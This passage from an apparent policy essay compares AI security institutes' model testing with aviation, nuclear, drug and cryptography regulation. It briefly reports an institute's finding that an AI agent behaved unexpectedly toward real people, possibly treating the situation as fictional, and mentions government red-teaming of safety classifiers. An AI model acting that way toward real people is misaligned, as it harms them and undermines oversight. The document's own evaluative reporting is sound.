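The report is a counterexample, since a public institute found and described behaviour in companies' models that it had not anticipated. It is also the kind of record that aviation authorities publish after an accident, and other testers can learn from the mistakes. But AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought the situation was fictional. AISI said it was still investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI. To explain why the agent acted as it did, an investigator might need to compare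 earlier versions of the model, or change part of its training and see whether the behaviour disappeared. Anthropic is much better placed to do that than AISI.

CAISI has had to gather some system knowledge from the people who run AI systems. NIST held workshops with practitioners and reviewed published research to describe how these systems are currently monitored after release. This is a sensible way to prepare a standard and resembles Edward Warner's survey of pilots and engineers in the 1930s, but it collects only what practitioners already believe and are willing to say.

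The institutes' publications may understate what their staff know about training models. AISI and CAISI concentrate on security risks, so they can be expected to publish more about hacking than about why a model learned a particular behavior. Even so, nothing they have published on training compares with what the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories knew about reactor fuel.

### How access can end

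Much of the institutes' best work depended on companies' permission. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers direct access to its safety classifiers' scores, so they could see how close an attack had come to succeeding. The two sides were in daily contact during important phases. An outsider with an ordinary account could not have worked this way. A company that disliked the results could offer less access next time, and testers who know this may be reluctant to embarrass it. The Zero Energy results so far cover only OpenAI's models, although the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) mentions plans to test other developers' models.

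A government can also cut off its own access. In February 2026, after Anthropic had objected to some military uses of its models, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using the company's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The defence secretary also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The dispute could affect the National Nuclear Security Administration's joint work with the company (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

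The dispute also reached the intelligence agencies. DiMolfetta reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) that parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for signals intelligence, lost access to the model in June. Anthropic challenged the supply-chain label in court and lost in September, as Croxton reported in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026). These events affected which models government testers could study, though they had nothing to do with the testers' competence.

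### What can keep results from a committee

Test results are of little use to a committee if its members can't see them. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that gave the security agencies a large part in assessing models. He told the treasury secretary, the director of the NSA and the director of the agency that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattacks to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The order's wider vetting scheme, under which the government could examine a model for up to a month before its release, was voluntary for developers.

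A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Senator Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two senior White House officials on 26 June about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He praised the NSA's expertise but asked the administration to let CAISI keep working alongside it and to publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that published evaluations both helped other researchers and warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

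CAISI published its assessment of Kimi K3 less than a month after Budd's letter, so any such order was not a lasting ban on all publication. The administration may have relented, or it may have objected mainly to publishing findings about American models.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a well-defended network could help criminals do the same. But a committee that includes many countries would have trouble using a secret benchmark. If an American member said that a model had exceeded the danger threshold but could not explain how the measurement was made, members from other countries would have to decide whether to trust the United States.

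The nuclear classifier suggests a partial solution, because NNSA passed on useful warning signs without revealing its weapons secrets. An agency could do something similar for a standards committee, but it would have to withhold more if the committee included Russia and China, as many IAEA committees do.

A committee could also lose some tacit knowledge when staff leave, such as which of Zero Energy's defences were hard to set up. No public figures seem to exist on how long technical staff stay at AISI or CAISI, but both institutes compete for them with companies that pay far more.

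### The controls on Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government acted against two AI models without first agreeing on how to assess them. Early that month, Anthropic had publicly released Fable 5, a limited version of its more capable Mythos 5. Ten days after Trump signed his executive order, the administration directed Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic complied by disabling both for all its customers.

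The reason made public was a potential security issue, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Anthropic said the issue did not justify the government's response. Officials may have had stronger evidence that they could not discuss. On 11 June, the day before the directive, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the Mythos tool had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to the head of the NSA, and the agency declined to comment.

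Even if Warner was right, he had shown that the tool was dangerous but not that it was more dangerous than its rivals. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives disputed the need for the controls for this reason, telling the government that Anthropic's Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good". They also said the directive was depriving defenders of a useful tool. A letter from more than 30 people in industry and universities also cited the need to repair vulnerable networks, as Kelley reported in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026).

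AISI and CAISI already had the means to help settle this disagreement by running the Anthropic models and their competitors on the same range, under the same conditions. Their Kimi K3 assessment noted that four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones in earlier tests, which gives some support to the experts' view that these skills were not unique to one company. But the agencies named in the executive order had had only ten days to begin work on their own benchmark and threshold, and it isn't publicly known whether officials made any such comparison before acting.

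By 1 July the Commerce Department had decided to lift the controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026). The government had forced a leading company to withdraw its best models for almost three weeks without publishing a test or threshold that another country could apply.

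## Accident inquiries: regulators who depended on industry's engineers

Investigators of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear disaster found that officials had relied heavily on the companies they were meant to check. The FAA misjudged the 737 MAX's handling in 2017, 74 years after NACA published its flying-qualities requirements. Two of the airliners soon crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. Japan had a nuclear regulator and a national nuclear laboratory when a tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in 2011.

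Regulators who depend on industry's engineers can miss a danger because they do not understand the technology or because nobody has told them the facts. They can also see a danger but lack the will to act. Training and laboratories improve officials' understanding, and a disclosure law can get them the facts, but these measures do little to help a regulator's own engineer whose managers side with the company.

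### The flight-control function

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, and Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep its handling similar, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). If the angle at which a wing meets the air, called the angle of attack, becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. When MCAS detected a large angle of attack, it moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilot.

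Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, where the aircraft might otherwise have broken the FAA's handling rules. MCAS changed the force that pilots felt on the control column, the kind of quantity Gilruth had measured in the 1940s. Flight tests then revealed unacceptable behaviour near the stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover that too. The low-speed version could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times as far as the original. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel the FAA set up after the crashes, describes the original purpose and the extension in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

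MCAS used only one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it more than 20 times. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019, it activated four times. Pilots could stop it by cutting power to the stabiliser, but most did not know MCAS existed. A Lion Air crew had cut the power the day before the first crash, with advice from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit.

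Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. At low speed MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so an unwanted activation would move it by

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees

before the pilot intervened, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. In ten seconds, MCAS could complete its full movement of 2.5 degrees. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know that a fault is coming. The review panel could find no studies to support that guidance, and several studies of ordinary pilots had found much longer delays. Here the weakness was in the government's own knowledge. The FAA had kept a reaction time that dated back to at least the 1960s without checking whether it suited modern cockpits.

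### Who checked Boeing's work

In 2005 the FAA changed how it managed its designees at manufacturers. Previously, it had appointed the engineers itself and given each one a regular contact at the agency. Under the new programme, Boeing chose and managed its own designees, about 1,500 of them. Designees had to try to settle questions inside the company first, and Boeing's rules let them contact FAA engineers directly only on narrow technical points.

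The FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 tasks, or 32 percent. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87 percent. The FAA initially kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents but later delegated those too.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior, and there were about 62 designees for each government engineer. The ratio alone does not prove that the office was too small, because much certification work is routine and the engineers did not need to repeat all of it. But they had to make the FAA's own safety findings as well as supervise Boeing's, and only two technical staff covered each of Boeing's airliner programmes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that a staff shortage may have kept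 FAA specialists out of the MAX project, and that some of the engineers who did take part knew little about key parts of it.

### What reached the FAA

The most detailed account of who knew what is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after obtaining about 600,000 pages of records, and it is more hostile to Boeing and the FAA than the panel's findings. Its main evidence on MCAS comes from Boeing's internal documents:

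| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation and found the result "catastrophic" | Four designees knew of the test, but investigators found no evidence that they told the FAA |
| 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system called Speed Trim, and a designee agreed | Early briefings presented MCAS as a change to Speed Trim that would activate only in limited conditions |
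| 2015 | A designee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor | The concern did not reach the FAA |
| March 2016 | Managers approved the more powerful version | FAA test pilots knew, but the office overseeing Boeing and the group responsible for pilot training did not |
| June 2016 | A designee questioned whether pilots could cope with repeated activations, and Boeing made minor adjustments | The concern did not reach the FAA |

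The staff who made the 2013 plan wrote that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". Within hours of approving a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove the system from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Congressional investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

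Boeing denied hiding MCAS. Its lawyer wrote to the committee in September 2020 that employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and airlines about MCAS by name and had called it new. This may well be true, because the review panel also found that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of the system. But Boeing had spread the description across several documents, many of them revisions of paperwork for the previous 737, and had briefed separate groups within the agency. It also kept important assumptions in internal documents and gave the FAA only a summary, too late to affect the design.

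The designees had the system knowledge that the FAA lacked, and at least two of them asked about the faults that later contributed to the crashes. But FAA rules did not require them to report such worries. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the designees who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

### Knowledge and will at the FAA

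Before the first crash, the FAA's main problem was lack of knowledge. The panel believed that fully informed FAA engineers would probably have demanded a formal analysis of MCAS, and that this would probably have exposed the main danger, which was that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface a pilot uses to raise the nose. The panel had the benefit of hindsight, but this was a traditional question about aircraft control, and FAA specialists were capable of asking it.

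Much of what the FAA lacked was information rather than expertise. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that the FAA "lacked the expertise" to understand MCAS, but the panel more often blamed poor communication and too little involvement. The FAA's own test pilots knew about the redesign, so the agency failed partly because it could not pass on what its staff had already learned. The evidence for a shortage of expertise is stronger in human factors, the study of how people use machines, because the FAA had very few such specialists working on certification.

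The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General came to a similar view. Its report *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An agency that misses a fatal flaw despite following its procedures probably needs different procedures, or staff with enough time and experience to look beyond them.

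Other findings do point to a lack of will. In at least two cases, FAA specialists with the knowledge to challenge Boeing thought a design was unsafe, and their managers overruled them. The designs were the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 49 percent of respondents thought the agency would not address safety concerns. One respondent compared meetings with Boeing to going to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff answered, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so, but the committee had heard similar complaints from whistleblowers.

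The clearest test of the FAA's willingness to act came after the Lion Air crash, when it knew what MCAS could do. In December 2018, its own analysts estimated that the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It had already ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for dealing with a runaway stabiliser, and it expected that to control the risk until then. After the second crash, regulators in China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did, although they knew less about the aircraft.

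The review panel shows how useful government experts can be when they have access. Apart from its chairman, it had 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, including those of Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which build no airliners. They spent two weeks going through Boeing's certification records and identified many specific faults in the FAA's rules and methods. None of them was an expert in aircraft maintenance, so they declined to say whether training for mechanics was adequate.

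### What Congress changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must approve each designee at an airliner manufacturer and provide advisers whom designees can consult. It must also check a company's assumptions about pilot behaviour before delegating findings on critical design features. The law forbids managers to interfere with designees, and it authorised extra money for the FAA to hire engineers and human-factors specialists.

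Most of these measures deal with missing information. They would have made it much harder for Boeing to change MCAS without the right officials finding out. The protections for designees also make it easier for company engineers to speak up, but Congress could do less about FAA managers who overrule their own staff.

Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, pressed the FAA to implement the law "without delay", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021). The DOT Inspector General doubted that the FAA could reliably spot the next serious problem at Boeing through its oversight, and made 14 recommendations, all of which the agency accepted. Three years later, an expert panel appointed under the law reported that Boeing had reorganised how it managed its designees, but that managers could still retaliate against them, for example through pay. The month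 before the panel reported, a door panel had blown out of a MAX in flight because of a manufacturing fault rather than a design fault.

The FAA still delegates work to Boeing after the reform. In May 2025 it gave Boeing a three-year renewal of its authority to use designees. In September it also let Boeing resume the final safety sign-off on some new aircraft, with the company and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. The FAA had taken this work away from Boeing in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787.

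### The safety record under delegation

Defenders of delegation can point to one of the best safety records of any industry. In the 20 years to 2018, deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation fell by 95 percent. Between 2010 and 2018, US airlines carried billions of people and had one passenger death. The FAA used designees throughout this period, and in 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

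The Joint Authorities Technical Review also accepted delegation. Most aviation authorities use it to get expertise they could not afford to employ, and the panel thought even extensive delegation was safe if the regulator stayed properly involved.

This record makes it hard to argue that dependence on company engineers usually leads to disaster. But it does not prove that the FAA's checks were good, because safer engines, better pilot training and lessons from earlier crashes also brought the death rate down. The American figures leave out both MAX crashes, since the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian. FAA certification affects the safety of passengers all over the world, so the record of American airlines alone is too narrow a measure of how well the FAA certifies aircraft.

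### Fukushima and the height of the wave

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, whose reactors stood about 10 metres above sea level. The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the station off from the electricity grid. Less than an hour later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high flooded most of the backup generators and the equipment that distributed their power. Without cooling, the fuel in three reactors melted.

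Japan's parliament set up its own commission to investigate the Fukushima accident, separate from the government's inquiry. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the commission held 900 hours of hearings and had ten members, including a seismologist, a chemist, two doctors and a journalist. The journalist, Mitsuhiko Tanaka, had once helped design reactor vessels. The commission's report, the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), called the accident "manmade".

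The Japanese state had useful knowledge of the tsunami hazard. In 2002 a government earthquake research body warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off the Pacific coast, and put the chance at about 20 percent within 30 years. That year, a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating tsunami heights at nuclear plants. TEPCO used that method and got 5.7 metres. In 2008 its engineers made a trial calculation based on the government's warning and got 15.7 metres. TEPCO's managers asked the society to study the matter further, and did not give the higher figure to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

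The commission found that power companies had been improperly involved in the society's work, and that NISA had adopted the method without checking whether it was sound. Industry had too much influence on this expert standards committee, and the regulator was either unable or unwilling to question its results. NISA could have questioned them without understanding reactors better than TEPCO did, by asking the government's own seismologists why their warning implied a much larger wave.

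TEPCO's delay helps to explain why NISA did not know the 15.7-metre figure, but NISA knew enough to act without it and mainly lacked the will. The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing to prepare for this, yet gave it no specific instructions to prepare.

Two other findings suggest the same. In the early 1990s, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate advisory body, decided that operators need not plan for a long loss of all power, then asked the operators themselves to write the justification. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, American regulators ordered nuclear power stations to prepare for losing large parts of a plant. NISA learned about these measures but did not pass them on to TEPCO. The inquiry commission thought they might have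 prevented the accident. NISA may have withheld them partly for secrecy, since the American order dealt with terrorism, but it could have required similar equipment without explaining where the idea came from.

### Why NISA's staff did not become experts

The commission also blamed a lack of expertise. It described a reversal of roles in which TEPCO, with its much greater technical knowledge, could delay or weaken rules its regulator proposed. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the commission called this "regulatory capture".

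NISA's staffing made this likely. The agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power, and Japanese officials commonly change jobs every two or three years. An official might learn how a reactor's emergency systems worked and then leave for a post in trade policy. This rotation also weakened officials' will to act. Someone who expects to return to promoting nuclear power has little reason to antagonize the industry, and can leave a tsunami wall that takes ten years to plan and build to a successor.

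The two explanations are harder to separate at Fukushima than in the MAX case because officials who know little will find it hard to insist on an expensive safety measure when the company's engineers say it is unnecessary, and they have little incentive to learn if their superiors do not want a confrontation. The commission placed the root causes in the system of organisation and regulation, not in the competence of particular individuals.

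Foreign experts had not seen how serious the problem was. An IAEA team that reviewed NISA in 2007 made some criticisms but gave a generally favourable account of Japan's regulatory system. Specialists visiting for a couple of weeks can examine laws and procedures, but they are less likely to find out how officials behave when a powerful company refuses a request.

### The regulator that replaced NISA

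In September 2012, Parliament replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which was separate from the economy ministry. A no-return rule, which the commission had also recommended, was meant to stop officials from going back to ministries that promote nuclear power, although the law allowed exceptions in the first five years. Many of the NRA's first staff came from NISA. In 2014, the NRA absorbed the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, a public body with several hundred technical specialists, and opened a training centre.

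The NRA issued much stricter rules on earthquakes and tsunamis in 2013 and applied them to existing plants. An IAEA team found in 2016 that the NRA still needed more skilled staff and better inspections. The NRA sent inspectors to train with the American regulator, and in 2020 it began a new inspection system that gave them much freer access to plants.

In November 2024 the NRA refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the Tsuruga 2 reactor. During the review, its staff noticed that the operator had altered descriptions in the drilling records it submitted. The new regulator had the expertise to notice the changes and was willing to refuse the restart, but it still relied on the operator to drill the holes and describe the rock.

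### The cases nobody investigates

Inquiries are good at reconstructing how a failure happened because investigators can demand emails, question engineers under oath and trace a warning from person to person. Without the inquiries into the MAX, the public would probably never have learned about the ten-second simulator test. But investigators only examine cases that ended in disaster, so they cannot tell how often a regulator depends on a company and no harm results.

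Finding out whether dependence makes accidents more likely would require comparing similar projects with different amounts of it. The MAX inquiries offer only a hint. The FAA let Boeing's designees accept about 40 percent of the project's certification plans from the start, which the review panel thought was unusual. But the panel did not examine other manufacturers thoroughly, and the House committee looked only at Boeing. Other manufacturers may have been given as much authority and produced safe aircraft, or aircraft with dangerous faults that never caused a crash.

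The 2011 tsunami is a better comparison because it hit several power stations under the same regulator. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, and the wave there was about 13 metres high. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built the plant nearly 15 metres above the sea after one of its engineers insisted on allowing for historical tsunamis, and the plant shut down safely. NISA had depended on Tohoku Electric's engineers too, but they had been more cautious than TEPCO's.

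The local government's work was decisive at the Tokai 2 power station, farther south. Ibaraki prefecture published a new tsunami estimate in 2007, and the plant's owner responded by raising the wall around its seawater pumps. The work was not quite finished when the tsunami arrived, and one of the three backup generators failed, but the other two kept the reactor cool. The prefecture had never built or licensed a reactor, but it had estimated the height of the water and told the company.

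## Comparison cases: drugs, cryptography and a new nuclear state

In nuclear power and aviation, the state was involved early and also kept paying for laboratories and staff, so it is unclear which of these gave regulators their expertise. Three other cases help separate the two explanations. Companies develop most medicines, yet the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has deep expertise of its own. In cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, government agencies were once far ahead of everyone else but lost much of their lead. The United Arab Emirates had no nuclear industry in 2008, but in 2020 it licensed its first power reactor to operate.

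### How the FDA came to know about medicines

Drug companies do most of the work of turning molecules into medicines, although public grants pay for much of the underlying biology. Until 1938 they could sell a new drug in the United States without showing the government any evidence. In 1937 more than 100 people died after taking an antibacterial syrup that its maker had mixed with a poisonous solvent, and Congress then required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

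In 1960 the FDA had only seven full-time and four part-time doctors to review new drugs. That September one of them, Frances Kelsey, who was also a pharmacologist, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She did not know that it caused birth defects, but she could see that the company had not shown it to be safe, and she repeatedly asked for more evidence. Her requests kept the drug off the US market until late 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress added a requirement that companies prove, through well-controlled studies, that a drug works.

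A company must now send the FDA its laboratory results and trial plan before it gives a new drug to people, and the FDA has 30 days to block the trial. When the company later applies to sell the drug, it must submit all its relevant studies, including those that failed, with data on individual patients. The FDA's own doctors, statisticians, chemists and toxicologists review the studies. A statistician can rerun the company's analysis and then try a different one, such as one that counts patients who dropped out as treatment failures. Inspectors visit some of the hospitals to compare the data with the original records. The European Medicines Agency has mostly relied on companies' own analyses, and only in 2022 began a pilot project to analyse patient data itself.

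Companies must submit their trial results to the FDA, which gives it knowledge that other experts lack. In 2008 Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and colleagues compared the agency's files on 74 antidepressant trials with journal reports of them. The FDA had judged 51 percent of the trials positive. Among the trials published in journals, 94 percent appeared positive, because most of the failed trials were unpublished and others were presented as successes. The FDA also sees the products of many competing companies, as NACA did with aircraft.

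Access to the records lets a reviewer challenge a company in detail. In 2010 an FDA reviewer, Thomas Marciniak, went through patients' files from a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone and concluded that the trial had missed heart problems among people taking it. The FDA restricted the drug and ordered an independent recount. The recount broadly supported the original figures, and the FDA lifted most of the restrictions in 2013. Marciniak may have been too suspicious, but the FDA could settle the question because it had the power to demand the files.

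The FDA also consults advisory committees of outside specialists, many of them university doctors, who usually vote in public. It does not have to follow their advice. One study of meetings between 2008 and 2015 found that the agency departed from 22 percent of the committees' recommendations, usually by being stricter. This suggests that its staff do not simply defer to whoever seems to know most.

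The FDA also helps to write international standards alongside industry. Regulators and drug companies' associations from the United States, Europe and Japan founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation in 1990. Experts from both sides draft its guidelines, on subjects such as how to analyse a clinical trial, but only the regulators adopt the final text. During drafting, an FDA statistician can draw on experience of many other companies' trials to contest a company's wording.

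### Who pays the reviewers

All this is expensive. Congress has let the FDA charge drug companies fees since 1992, partly because patients were waiting years for reviews. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026, so three such fees would exceed CAISI's annual appropriation. Fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human medicines, and its drug centre grew to more than 5,000 staff. The government can still cut that workforce. In 2025 it announced it would cut about 3,500 jobs across the FDA, though it said it would spare drug reviewers.

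Critics object that the fees make the FDA dependent on the companies it regulates. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so it does not buy a particular decision. But Congress must renew the fees every five years, and the FDA first negotiates with industry over goals for the money, including review deadlines. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data.

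The approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows that an agency with expertise can still get too close to a company. In November 2020, none of the 11 members of an advisory committee voted to accept the one favourable trial from the manufacturer, Biogen, as the main evidence that the drug worked. An FDA statistician had also objected. The FDA approved the drug anyway the following June, on the grounds that it removed a protein from the brain, and three committee members resigned. Congressional investigators later found that FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year. The FDA had the expertise to see that the evidence was weak, much as some of the aviation agency's engineers had seen faults in Boeing's designs before their managers overruled them.

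### The Data Encryption Standard

In cryptography, by contrast, secret government agencies, above all the NSA, did the most advanced work for much of the twentieth century. By the early 1970s banks and civilian departments needed encryption too. The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, asked the NSA to help judge candidates for a public standard and invited proposals in May 1973. None met its criteria, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, and the bureau received IBM's algorithm only after a second call in August 1974.

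The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, scrambles a 64-bit block of text in 16 rounds. In each round it combines half the block with part of a secret key and passes the result through eight lookup tables, called S-boxes. IBM published the tables but not the reasons for choosing them, so outsiders suspected a hidden weakness.

One of the designers finally gave the reasons in Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. The IBM team had known since at least 1974 about a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and follows the difference through the rounds. If a and b are the inputs from two messages and k is the key, then

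(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference entering an S-box without knowing the key. If certain differences usually come out the other side, the attacker can trace them to the end and work back to the key.

IBM chose S-boxes that made this difficult. For any given input difference, each output difference occurred at most a quarter of the time. If the steps were independent, a pattern that had to pass through ten S-boxes would survive at most about once in a million attempts. To break DES this way, an attacker would have to get the target machine to encrypt more than a thousand trillion bytes of text the attacker had chosen.

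IBM kept the attack secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing it would have given up a US advantage over other countries. Academics had to rediscover it, and they published the full method only around 1990. The NSA evidently understood the attack some 15 years earlier, but so did IBM, so expertise was not confined to the state even in this state-born field.

Because of the secrecy, other experts could not check the standard properly. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) reports that experts at a government workshop in September 1977 judged the algorithm sound but complained that IBM would not share all its design criteria. The National Science Foundation, which funded university research, regarded the NSA as the only part of the government with competent cryptographers.

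Accounts differ on what the NSA changed. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier writes in *The Legacy of DES* that the agency altered the algorithm and cut the key length by more than half. The Senate staff concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design, although it had indirectly helped with the S-boxes and had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough.

The final key had 56 bits, which gives about 72 quadrillion possibilities. One scientist predicted in 1976 that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try them all in a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. Eight more bits would have made the search 256 times as long, or more than a year and a half. The NSA had helped protect users against an attack they had never heard of, while encouraging a key short enough for a rich government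 to search. Both would have suited an agency that protects American messages and reads foreign ones, though this does not prove that was the motive.

DES also gave university researchers a serious algorithm to study, and their field grew as they studied it. When NIST needed a replacement in 1997, it held an open competition in which cryptographers from many countries attacked one another's designs. In 2000 NIST chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. The NSA gave advice, but NIST no longer depended on the agency to find out whether a candidate was weak.

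### A standard with a possible back door

NIST still trusted the NSA too much in a less familiar area. Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys, and in 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways to generate them. The NSA had promoted one of the four, Dual_EC_DRBG.

This generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points mathematicians can add together and multiply by whole numbers. At each step it has a secret number s. It outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of sQ, then takes the horizontal coordinate of sP as its next secret number. Suppose that whoever chose the points kept a number d for which P = dQ. Then

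d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

so that person could turn an output into the generator's next secret number and predict everything it produced afterwards. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, but an attacker can simply try all 65,536 possibilities. Without d, nobody knew a practical way to do this.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the danger in 2007 but could not show that anyone had the number d. NIST left the generator in the standard. In September 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened a standard and pushed it through an international committee, where the agency became the standard's sole editor. NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG that month and removed it from its guidance the next year. Nobody has published d, so the evidence against the NSA consists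 of the leaked documents, the generator's design and the agency's part in promoting it.

The affair shows why a standards committee should be wary of its best-informed member. The NSA's concealed purpose was hard to detect because the agency had more relevant expertise than almost any other participant. In 2014 an outside panel that reviewed NIST's procedures urged it to employ more cryptographers so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. Suspicion of the NSA lasted, and in 2018 an international standards group declined to adopt two of the agency's encryption algorithms, Simon and Speck, after delegates from several allied countries questioned its motives.

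### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

In 2026 companies discovered cryptographic weaknesses and the NSA asked for restraint. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the algorithm that replaced DES. Neither attack affected any system in use. Over the following months, though, the companies privately reported more serious findings to the government.

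On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". They urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods intended to resist quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, reporting that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods and planned to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027.

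The joint statement did not mention a pause in research. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such work at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see important findings first. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused.

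OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that the government should decide who sees such work and when. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, welcomed careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Her argument is strongest if rivals have similar models. A short delay could still help if it gives banks and hospitals time to replace vulnerable systems.

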